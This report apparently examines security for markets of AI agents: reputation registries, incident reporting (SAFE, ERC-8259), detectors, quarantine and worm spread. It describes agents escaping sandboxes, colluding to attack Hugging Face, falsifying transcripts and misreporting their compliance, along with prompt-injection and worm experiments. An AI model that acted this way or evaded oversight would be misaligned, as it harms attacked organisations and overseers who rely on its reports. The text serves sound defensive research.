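Fixed rating ranges and a limit on each rater are the easiest measures to justify, because they stop the most extreme attacks without excluding honest clients. Some developers already use a fixed range. The Nuwa project, for example, forces all ratings in its version of the contract to be between 0 and 100.

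Requiring a payment with each rating would add little to the cost of faking ratings, because an attacker can pay itself. At the 1.7 cents per transfer that Anduin's designers assumed, Foxglove's operator could back five fake ratings with such payments for about 8.5 cents in fees, or about 10 cents including the cost of the ratings on Base. Weighting each rating by the amount paid doesn't solve this unless, as in Anduin, the money has to go to somebody the attacker does not control. If ratings required a deposit instead, fewer honest clients would file them, because they would first have to put money at risk.

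Capping the number of ratings counted from each funder's clients would discard fewer ratings than deleting every flagged one, which the researchers did to measure the damage. If Newbury's only ratings came from ten honest clients who had all used the same exchange, deletion would leave it with none. A cap of two would leave it with two, but it would still lose eight honest ratings because of where its clients bought their coins.

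Xiong and colleagues also advise against combining scores across chains until each chain's ratings are reliable and agents can prove they are the same agent on each chain. Otherwise, an attacker could buy ratings on the cheapest chain and use them everywhere.

### The registry in late 2026

The standard was still a draft in July 2026, according to 0G Labs (2026), which had just deployed the identity and reputation contracts on its own blockchain. Registration has continued anyway. In their October paper on AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets, over three times the audit's total. However, their figure may include chains that the audit left out, and it is not a count of working agents.

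OB-David's later study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found a seemingly more favourable pattern on Ethereum up to 9 June, where more active agents tended to have better reputations after adjustments. OB-David does not claim that activity causes a better reputation. The correlation could arise because good agents attract more business, or because operators that manufacture ratings also manufacture activity.

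The Validation Registry could supply the evidence that most ratings lack, but it was not yet in use. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in April as running only on test networks, while the standard's working group finished its procedure for hardware attestation. The October revision of the audit still reported no deployment on the three main chains. At least one team is ready to use it. AgentChain's developer wrote on Ethereum's forum that the system, which settles disputes over repeated computations, fits the registry's interface. Even when the registry opens, the importer will have to check who runs the validator Foxglove has chosen, and the standard provides no list of trustworthy validators.

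## Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents across the network

When one of Harbour's clients finds that its files have gone to a stranger, it has to alert the brokerage, the brokerage's other clients and any operators whose agents might obey the same hidden instruction, because a bad rating will not stop the theft. The recipients must be able to check the report.

### Flaws, incidents and accusations

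| Report | Example | Who should get it first | What they have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an agent or its software | Harbour obeys instructions hidden in invoices | Harbour's operator, and the model's developer if the model is at fault | Whether the attack can be repeated |
| An incident that has happened | Harbour sent clients' files to an unknown address this morning | Harbour's operator and the clients whose files it held | What was taken, and when |
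| An accusation against a named agent | Foxglove invents its tariff codes | The directory | Whether the claim is true, and whether the accuser gains from it |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects. The theft of the files is therefore an incident even before anyone knows its cause, so the client can report it without first diagnosing Harbour's fault.

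Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of flaws, but these procedures suit AI poorly. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) described a growing disconnect between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security. One difficulty is that an ordinary software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, which a patch can replace, whereas Harbour's tendency to obey hidden text comes from the model. Harbour's operator may only be able to make the attack less likely to work.

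Accusations need the most care. Privately notifying Foxglove's operator, which already knows about the fraud, would only give it time to return under a new name. But if a directory published every accusation, a competitor could shut Newbury down with a single message.

### From evidence to publication

The client's report about Harbour should go through six steps. An agent can do part of the work at each step, but a person with authority over the systems involved must make some of the decisions.

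| Step | What an agent can do | What needs an operator or another person |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Save messages, times and addresses | Decide which confidential material may leave the company |
| Private notice | Fill in a form and send it to a known contact | Read the notice and take responsibility for it |
| Verification | Repeat the attack on an isolated copy | Authorise the test and settle disputes |
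| Warning | Pass on a signed alert and pause its own dealings | Decide whom to warn and what to reveal |
| Repair | Propose and test a fix | Install it, replace stolen passwords and compensate clients |
| Publication | Draft the account | Choose when to publish |

The client's agent should save its own evidence, because Harbour's account of events may be false. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule at work. Across ten models, agents falsely claimed that they had complied in 60 of the 172 reports sampled, and in another 48 they described the action without calling it a violation. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10.

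The client should send the private notice to a person at the brokerage, because the attacker may read it first if it goes to Harbour. A directory could therefore require every operator to list a security contact that somebody monitors.

When a model used by many operators has a fault, reporting it to one contact isn't enough. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that flaws affecting everyone are reported to only one company. Their system, FLARE-AI, is meant to route a single report to everybody who needs it. At its release in July 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

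The brokerage can verify the report by giving an isolated copy of Harbour the same invoice and some dummy files, then checking where the files go. It should run the test several times, since a model may follow the instruction on one run and not on the next. The client should not run this test on the live agent, because sending Harbour a malicious invoice would itself be an attack.

The brokerage can warn Harbour's clients before it finishes verifying the report. Harbour does five jobs a day and each theft costs a client $5,000, so each day without a warning costs clients $25,000. If the brokerage provisionally asks them to send no files until further notice and the report turns out to be wrong, it loses a few days' business.

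### Warnings and repairs in the Hugging Face incident

Publishing how an attack works can lead others to join it. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

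At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the message board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and by 16:00 one of them could run its own code on the servers.

A public warning that contained a working method would reach readers similar to the board's, though the board was not a warning service. Harbour's clients need to know which agent to avoid and which address received the files, but not the text of the hidden instruction. The brokerage can hold that text back until other operators have had time to protect their agents. Even without the method, a warning shows attackers that Harbour is worth trying, so the brokerage should stop the agent before sending one.

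Secrecy can also help attackers. One agent in the incident considered not posting a method to the board, apparently because heavy use might lead someone to patch the flaw. A brokerage that never publishes a flaw leaves it open in every similar agent whose operator hasn't heard of it.

Warnings also need signatures. On 13 July, an agent on the board accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages, and at least 19 of them posted public keys. As with agent cards, a signature did not show who held the key, but a directory that links keys to operators could provide this information for warnings.

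The incident also included a failed repair. Agents obtained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and OpenAI began to investigate after the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. It worked on the flaw that had given them access, switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased their messages, and restarted the experiments on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages in the new store, because ordinary permissions still let them create entries there. By 13 July they had administrator credentials again. After a repair, the operator should therefore test for the original misbehaviour as well as the flaw it fixed.

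### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

No widely adopted system yet collects such lessons from different companies. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a request for comments on one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft. These companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* connects the proposal to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

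According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Operators would also report certain near misses. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not exempt its operator from reporting, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

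Harbour's theft would qualify. Suppose the brokerage is a member and learns of the theft on a Thursday morning.

| Deadline | What the brokerage must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| Sunday morning (72 hours) | Notify customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| The following Wednesday (four business days) | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
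| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported the 72-hour limit, and Axios reported the others. These limits are short by the standards of company lawyers but long compared with how quickly agents act. Another brokerage with the same flaw could process 30 more jobs between Thursday and Wednesday, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from reading files to running code in less than 12 hours.

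A preliminary report after 30 days may also be badly incomplete. On 12 August, 30 days after the last major activity against Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts it had given the outside investigators covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. Wijk and colleagues received a fuller set later that week, and only then learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. SAFE's preliminary reports would be most useful if members corrected them as more evidence came in.

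SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the industry can learn from them. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls without assigning blame. It might also publish tests and detection rules that members could run on their own agents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the program that carries out an agent's actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Members would have to preserve the harness's records, including prompts, tool calls and permissions.

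SAFE's evidence would be more reliable if members recorded it on a machine that the agent cannot reach. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents broke out of their containers and interfered with the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small tests that were easy to spot, and the preparations for them remained visible.

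The comparison also has a legal weakness. American pilots have a strong reason to report to NASA, because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Axios points out that SAFE offers no such safe harbour, so a brokerage that reported the theft might be supplying evidence to a client's lawyers. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the draft and has less to lose than a small brokerage with one serious incident.

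The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. SAFE has features of both, since its members choose to join but then accept deadlines. Government agencies could attend only as observers, without control. Confidentiality would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether members had reported everything. Even the Hugging Face investigators, who had unusual access, acknowledged that concern about discouraging future cooperation had influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction.

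SAFE would also do little about Foxglove. A fraudulent operator has no reason to join, and the reportable events Axios lists don't include inventing tariff codes.

In early September 2026, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) listed SAFE among the alliance's active projects but still described it as proposed. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia was stepping back so that no single vendor would steer the alliance. It is unclear whether SAFE had accepted any reports by December.

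### ERC-8259: a public threat registry

A draft Ethereum standard, *ERC-8259*, would do nearly the opposite by publishing accusations on a blockchain, where other programs could act on them immediately. Its author, who posts as ibonon, is also building a security product that uses the standard.

Each threat signal names an agent and a reporter, links to further details, and gives a threat level from 0 to 4. Level 0 is harmless, 3 is an attempted exploit and 4 is confirmed malicious. The signal can also raise or lower the agent's reputation score, which runs from 0 to 1,000. A smart contract could then decide whether to deal with the agent:

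| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Score above 700 and threat level 0 or 1 | Allow |
| Score from 300 to 700 | Restrict |
| Score below 300, or threat level 3 or 4 | Reject |

A true warning about Harbour could therefore stop every participating client from dealing with Harbour within minutes. But a competitor's false level 3 signal about Newbury would have the same effect, whatever Newbury's score. The rules also give no decision for an agent with a score of 800 and a threat level of 2.

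The draft lists false threat reporting first among its security risks. Its countermeasures are still under discussion, and each has a weakness:

- Requiring several signers would stop a lone slanderer, but not one with 40 accounts unless the registry can tell that they belong to the same party.
- Stakes for reporters require someone to judge which reports are false.
- Limiting how fast a score can change would slow down true warnings too. If Harbour's score could fall by at most 50 points a day, it would take six days to go from 990 to below 700.

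The proposed interface has a function for submitting a threat report but none for withdrawing or answering one. The draft also has no private stage, so the operator and potential attackers would learn of a flaw at the same time.

A commenter from Agent Health Monitor, a company that scores about 20,000 agent accounts, proposed publishing a confidence level with each score, as Cairn does, so that a contract could require more evidence instead of rejecting the agent. Adding confidence levels to threat signals would help too. A client could then withhold confidential files for a day after a single unverified accusation, but reject the agent only after a verified one.

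Ibonon reports more than 380 threat signals on a test network. This shows that the software can record signals, but not how many of them were true.

### Weak reports and the cost of checking them

Honest reporters can also overwhelm a channel, because agents suspect flaws much faster than anyone can confirm them. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 runs in which an agent searched open-source software for vulnerabilities. Verifying a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as forming the suspicion. In an average run, the agent suspected 32 flaws and began to check 24, but agents abandoned 63% of their checks.

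Zhang and colleagues tried to waste attackers' time by planting harmless code that looked vulnerable. Agents with the same budget found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws. The study did not cover reporting channels, but the same imbalance between forming suspicions and checking them would affect one. If the agent sent all 32 suspicions to a maintainer without checking any, and checking took the maintainer as long as it would take the agent, the maintainer would need about 355 times as long to check them as the agent had spent forming each one. Planted code could add to the load, because agents that skipped verification might report it as a real flaw.

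The maintainer can shift the work back to reporters by accepting only reports that include a working demonstration, which is usually much quicker to run than to build. This suits software flaws. It works less well for Harbour's client, which can show that its files reached a stranger but cannot reproduce the attack without the malicious invoice.

A bond is another option. The reporter deposits money, gets it back with a reward if the report is right, and loses it if the report is wrong. Suppose the reward is $100 and the bond is $25. A reporter who thinks the report has a probability p of being right expects to gain

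100p − 25(1 − p)

The expected payoff from reporting is positive when p is above 25/125, or 20%. In general, p must exceed the bond divided by the sum of the bond and the reward. A bond of $400 raises the threshold to 400/500, or 80%.

| | Bond of $25 | Bond of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting pays above | 20% | 80% |
| Expected result for a reporter who is 50% sure | Gains $37.50 | Loses $150 |
| Expected result for a reporter who is 90% sure | Gains $87.50 | Gains $50 |
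| Checks per real flaw, if every report is exactly at the threshold | 5 | 1.25 |

The larger bond filters out most weak reports, but it also excludes reporters who can't spare $400. A small importer that is 90% sure of its report about Harbour would gain on average by filing it, but may not have the money for the deposit. The bond also wouldn't deter a competitor of Newbury that expects to earn $2,000 from Newbury's suspension, because the competitor would still profit after forfeiting $400 for a false accusation.

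The bonds can also give the recipient a bad incentive. If each check costs $50 and reports are at the 80% threshold, the recipient spends $62.50 on checks for each real flaw and collects $100 in forfeited bonds. If it also judges the reports, it profits by rejecting good ones. A third party should hold the bonds and settle disputes.

The right threshold depends on what the report triggers. A 5% chance of preventing a $5,000 theft is worth $250, so the brokerage should welcome a report of a suspicion that costs $50 to check. A private notice that only leads to a check should therefore require little or no bond. A larger bond makes more sense for a public accusation that would stop an agent from working, perhaps with an exemption for reporters whose earlier accusations proved correct.

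### Whether agents report one another

Bonds and forms don't help if the agents that witness misconduct don't report it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated, then checked whether their final reports mentioned the cheating. About 30% did. Telling agents to expect an auditor did not significantly change this rate (31.0% compared with 29.0%), but the rate varied greatly between models.

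| Model | Mentioned the cheating, no auditor expected | Mentioned the cheating, auditor expected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Other models | 0% to 20% | 0% to 20% |

If ten independent witnesses each reported 10% of the time, at least one would report in 65% of cases. But ten agents running on the same model may all stay silent for the same reason, so a network gains more from a mix of models than from more witnesses.

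These agents were already writing a report and only had to include what they had seen. The agents in the Hugging Face incident would have had to warn someone on their own initiative, and none did. Wijk and colleagues had a language model search all roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that warned a human or considered doing so. It found three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user."

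A few agents objected. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. So an objection from a peer could change an agent's behaviour. But some agents treated the message board as the authority to consult. One found an exposed private key and posted a call for urgent containment to the board, whose readers included the agents carrying out the attack.

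The search may have missed some attempts. The language model that ran it, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model. Many transcripts also had small gaps. However, these problems are unlikely to have hidden a widespread habit of warning people.

Agents that have a way to report problems may still not use it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of training agents with collective rewards, tested them in simulated safety problems at different stages of training. In one scenario, at least one agent alerted the evaluations team in 77% of runs at step 50 of training, 20% at step 100 and none from step 186 onwards. The agents continued to consider reporting for most of that time, and at step 180 their reasoning still mentioned alerting the team in at least 97% of runs. The study suggests that training may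 have offered no reward for reporting, but did not test this explanation. Agents continued to refuse to join an attack even under pressure from their peers, so an operator cannot assume that an agent that behaves well will report others that don't. Operators should test reporting separately, and again whenever the model changes.

An operator can also make reporting part of an agent's job. A prompt in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) tells agents to document violations and report them through the system's channels when they are asked to supervise others. This would at least address the agents that treated reporting as someone else's task.

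*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) goes further and argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, which means breaking a duty of confidentiality to protect the public. An attacker could exploit this ability by sending an invoice that contains fake evidence of a crime and the address of a fake regulator. The importer's agent might then send its confidential files to that address. Operators can reduce this risk by letting agents report only to contacts fixed in advance. The first contact would normally be the agent's own operator, but if the agent works for Foxglove, its operator is the one committing the fraud. A second fixed contact at the directory would cover that case.

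## Detecting and isolating compromised agents

A monitor that watches what Harbour does could catch the theft on the first job, before anyone notices a loss. The monitor has to distinguish a hijacked agent from an honest one that is doing something new. Computer scientists have looked to immunology for ways to make this distinction since the 1990s.

### Ideas borrowed from immunology

The body destroys young T-cells that react to its own tissue, so the survivors react mostly to foreign material. In 1994, Stephanie Forrest and co-workers turned this process into an algorithm called negative selection. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) divides it into three phases:

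1. Record normal behaviour, which the algorithm treats as "self".
2. Generate random detectors and discard any that match the normal records.
3. Watch new behaviour and raise an alarm when a surviving detector matches it.

*Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) describes Lisys, an early system built this way. Its detectors were strings of ones and zeros, and a detector matched a record if the two agreed in a set number of consecutive positions.

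A monitor for Harbour could describe each outgoing message with four digits, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. In order, the digits record whether the address is new, whether the message carries client files, whether it requests a payment, and whether it is sent outside office hours. Suppose a match requires three neighbouring digits to agree. During training, Harbour sends files to known addresses (0100) and writes to new addresses without attaching files (1000).

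| Random detector | Comparison with normal messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Last three digits agree with 0100 | Discard |
| 1101 | No three neighbouring digits agree with either message | Keep |
| 0110 | No three neighbouring digits agree with either message | Keep |

When the hijacked Harbour sends a client's files to the attacker during office hours, the message is encoded as 1100. Its first three digits match detector 1101, which raises the alarm even though no one programmed the monitor with a description of theft.

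The body's immune system responds faster to a microbe it has met before, and an artificial immune system can imitate this by keeping the detectors that caught real attacks. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (2008) compares this to the response after immunisation.

In 1994, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed danger theory, which says that the immune system responds to signs of damage rather than to everything foreign. A monitor based on it would tolerate a new address until there was a sign of damage, such as a burst of failed logins or a client's complaint. That should reduce false alarms, but complaints from Harbour's clients would come two weeks too late.

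### Where the comparison fails

An agent's normal behaviour changes much faster than the body's own tissue does. When Harbour delivers papers for a new client for the first time, it sends files to a new address, and the monitor records this as 1100, the same as the theft.

Retraining the monitor can create blind spots. Suppose Harbour starts sending files to known addresses at night (0101). The last three digits of detector 1101 match this new normal message, so the algorithm discards the detector. The only other detectors that could match the theft, 1100 and 0100, also match normal messages, so no detector can now catch it.

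Negative selection also takes more computation as the training records accumulate, because fewer random detectors survive. If a detector has a 1% chance of matching any one normal record, independently of the others, 37% of detectors survive 100 records but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. *The DCA:SOMe Comparison* (2010) recounts that negative selection first succeeded at spotting unusual sequences of requests from programs to an operating system. When researchers applied it to network connections, they found problems with scaling and too many false positives. A monitor can instead store examples of normal behaviour and flag everything else, but it must then keep those examples up to date.

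Attackers can also study a detector and try variations until one gets past it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested a way of marking text so that agents could distinguish other agents' messages from their user's instructions. The marking stopped every attack at first, but after Lee and Tiwari adapted the attack to it, 76% of attempts succeeded.

Mistakes also do more harm in a market than in a body. The body can replace a healthy cell it kills by mistake, but a newcomer such as Newbury may not survive being cut off from its first clients.

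### Detectors for groups of language-model agents

Newer detectors examine messages between agents. *G-Safeguard* (Wang et al., 2025) and *SentinelNet* (2025) try to identify the attackers in a group. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) also looks for infected agents, meaning honest agents that an attacker has misled and that now mislead others. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang et al., 2026) proposes building defences into each agent.

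| System | What it observes | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | A graph of who sends what to whom | Cuts the attackers' links | Tests with misleading prompts, malicious tools and poisoned memories |
| SentinelNet | Contributions to a debate | Gives agents credit scores and removes the lowest-ranked | Tests on six datasets |
| INFA-Guard | The message graph and changes in each agent's replies | Replaces attackers and corrects infected agents' replies | Tests with the same three kinds of attack, on two models |
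| Agent-Native Immune System | Reasoning, memory, tool calls and messages | Creates and shares "vaccines", and blocks or quarantines | None: it is only an architecture |

INFA-Guard converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every agent, it combines the latest reply, the change since the previous one and the average so far. A neural network uses these and the messages from the agent's neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. An infected agent must have received the false information from a neighbour, so INFA-Guard rechecks the classification if an apparently infected agent has only healthy neighbours.

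It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from the infected agents' replies. Treating infected agents matters because they keep spreading the attack. When Zhou and colleagues dealt only with the original attackers, the attack's success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools than when they dealt with both groups.

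The next table gives the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly after three rounds. All agents ran on GPT-4o mini. Inspector is an older defence that adds an agent to review the others' messages.

| Attack | No defence | Inspector | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 26.9% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
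| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memories | 38.3% | 25.5% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard's advantage is largest against malicious tools and poisoned memories. Some of the remaining failures on the question sets may be ordinary mistakes, since the measure counts any wrong answer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with the model Qwen3-235B, another defence, AgentSafe, cut the success rate of malicious tools to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. This is the one exception in those results to their claim that INFA-Guard is the best in every scenario.

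The detector also worked in larger groups without retraining. Among 50 agents, it reduced the failure rate after three rounds from 17.3% to 9.2%. However, it needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it can't act until after at least one round of messages, by which time Harbour could already have sent a client's files away.

INFA-Guard suits a group of agents that one organisation runs. In an open market, few brokerages would let a monitor read all their messages with clients, and nobody could replace Harbour with a copy of a competitor's agent.

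*SentinelNet* spreads the defence across the agents, so an attacker has no central monitor to take over. It reports near-perfect detection within two rounds of debate and recovers up to 95% of the accuracy lost to attackers. Like MiniRep, it needs answers from several agents to compare. Removing the lowest-ranked agents also requires a good estimate of how many attackers there are, because some agent always ranks last, even in an honest group.

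### Vaccines and planted memories

In the Agent-Native Immune System, a vaccine is a defence against one kind of attack. It can be a rule, such as a list of permitted tools, or a small adjustment to the model's internal calculations. Shen and colleagues would test each new vaccine on examples of harmless behaviour and reject it if it blocked too many, which is essentially negative selection again. They call the share of harmless behaviour that a vaccine blocks its autoimmunity rate, and suggest a limit of 1% to 5%. If Harbour takes 200 harmless actions a day, even a vaccine with a 1% rate would block about two of them.

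Agents would then send successful vaccines to one another, each with a signature and an expiry date. Each vaccine would identify its target by a hash, a short code computed from the attack pattern. With an ordinary hash, rewording the attack changes the code, so agents could not recognise a variant from the identifier alone. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the vaccines under realistic attack, that constant self-monitoring may be too slow for some uses, and that it is unclear who is responsible if a vaccine wrongly blocks an agent.

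*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné et al., 2025) tested a simpler kind of vaccine in simulations where agents worked towards a shared goal after an attacker had taken over one of them. Some of the other agents received false memories of having safely handled malicious messages, and others received general safety instructions. Both defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

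That drawback matters to the importer, because ordinary customs work involves unusual requests from strangers. An agent that has learned to distrust them may also refuse a supplier's legitimate correction to an invoice. An operator should therefore test a vaccine on ordinary jobs as well as attacks.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few agents are compromised. Suppose 10 of a network's 10,000 agents are compromised, and a detector catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it would flag about 100 honest agents and fewer than 10 compromised ones.

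- It flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 compromised agents on average.
- It also flags 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 honest agents.
- Only 9.5 / 109.4, or about 9%, of its alarms are correct.

A second detector with the same error rates can help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If the network acts only when both detectors agree, it flags about 9.0 compromised agents and 1.0 honest one, so 90% of alarms are correct, but it misses nearly 10% of compromised agents instead of 5%.

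Two detectors built on the same language model may make the same mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, about 50 honest agents remain flagged and only 15% of alarms are correct. A detector that reads messages would be better paired with a simple program that checks where files go, since that program doesn't use a language model.

How often the detector runs also affects how many honest agents it flags. If it makes an independent decision every hour with a 1% false-positive rate, it will flag about 21% of honest agents at least once over a day. A vendor's claim of a 1% rate is hard to interpret unless the vendor specifies whether the rate is per message, per hour or over an agent's whole history.

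Temporarily quarantining suspect agents can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. A hijacked agent like Harbour costs its clients $25,000 a day. Stopping an honest agent for a day costs about $750 if it does five jobs, each earning it $50 and saving its clients $100. When 9% of alarms are correct, quarantining each suspect agent for a day prevents an average loss of about $2,170 per alarm and costs about $685. If tight permissions limited each theft to $400, quarantine would prevent only about $174 per alarm, so it would be better to investigate first.

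These averages don't show that the benefit goes to clients who avoid theft, while about 100 honest operators lose a day's work. A directory could compensate those operators from its members' fees, or start with a milder measure, such as holding the agent's payments and outgoing files while it continues its other work.

### How fast quarantine must work

A compromised agent may also infect others. If it contacts 20 agents an hour, hijacks 5% of those it contacts and operates for two hours before quarantine, the average number of new infections it causes is

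20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2

The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of agents that each compromised agent infects. At 2, ten compromised agents infect 20 others, which infect 40, and so on until few vulnerable agents remain. If quarantine takes 45 minutes, the number falls to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about 40 agents, including the first ten.

This calculation assumes that the detector catches every compromised agent. Suppose it catches 95% within 45 minutes, but the other 5% operate for a full day. The average compromised agent then remains active for

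0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 24 = 1.9 hours

At one infection an hour, the reproduction number is 1.9, almost as high as when every quarantine took two hours. Requiring two detectors to agree would raise it further, to about 3, because nearly 10% of compromised agents would be missed. A network may therefore want to restrict an agent temporarily after one alarm and require a second alarm before isolating it for longer.

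Limiting how many others each agent may contact also slows the compromised agents that the detector misses. With a limit of eight contacts an hour, the reproduction number would be only about 0.77 even if 5% of compromised agents went unnoticed for a day. This limit would hardly affect Harbour's five jobs a day, but it would seriously restrict an agent that searches a large market for prices.

### Measured spread of self-copying instructions

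A malicious instruction can make an agent pass it on to others. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. If each agent talks to one other per round, the number infected can at most double each round, so reaching all 10 agents would take at least four rounds and reaching all 50 at least six. The outbreak died out when the agents' memory systems treated the instruction as unimportant and stopped retrieving it.

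Lee and Tiwari also tested defences in applications where agents pass work along a chain. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Combining these labels with the marks, which had earlier let through 76% of adapted attacks, stopped every attack in the test. Combining the labels with an explicit rule against changing the user's instructions reduced the success rate to 3%. But Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated attacks can get past such defences.

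*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading instruction on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. The instruction installed itself, acted and spread to another agent in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Assuming five contacts per round of interaction, the paper estimated that each infected agent would infect between 2.0 and 4.2 others per round.

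Zhang and colleagues then modelled an outbreak among 40,000 agents. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, infection settled at about 95% of the network or more. Cleaning half each round still left between 37% and 58% infected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot contain the worm, but their formula implies that a high enough cleaning rate would end the outbreak. That rate is about 67% of infected agents per round for the most resistant model and about 81% for the least resistant, which few operators could reach by hand.

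The model also assumes that a cleaned agent can catch the same infection again immediately. If cleaning also fixed the vulnerability, the outbreak would eventually run out of agents to infect.

The defences differed greatly in effect. These results come from four of the five models.

| Defence | Full attack succeeded | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | Everything |
| General advice to be careful | 55% | Most infections |
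| Advice to treat outside content as data | 53% | Most infections |
| Specific rules protecting the agent's settings | 37% | More than a third of attacks |
| Blocking the commands used in the attack | 0% | The instruction still persisted in 75% of trials and spread in 70% |
| A sandbox that discards changes after each session | 0% | Nothing |

Blocking commands prevented completed attacks as well as the sandbox did, but it left agents that did no immediate harm and still infected others. A detector that checks only for stolen files would miss these agents.

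The sandbox worked because the instruction could not make lasting changes to the agent. It protects only while the agent stays inside, and in the Hugging Face incident some agents broke out of their containers. Adoption is also low. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox switched on. Most were templates or backups, so they are an imperfect sample of working agents.

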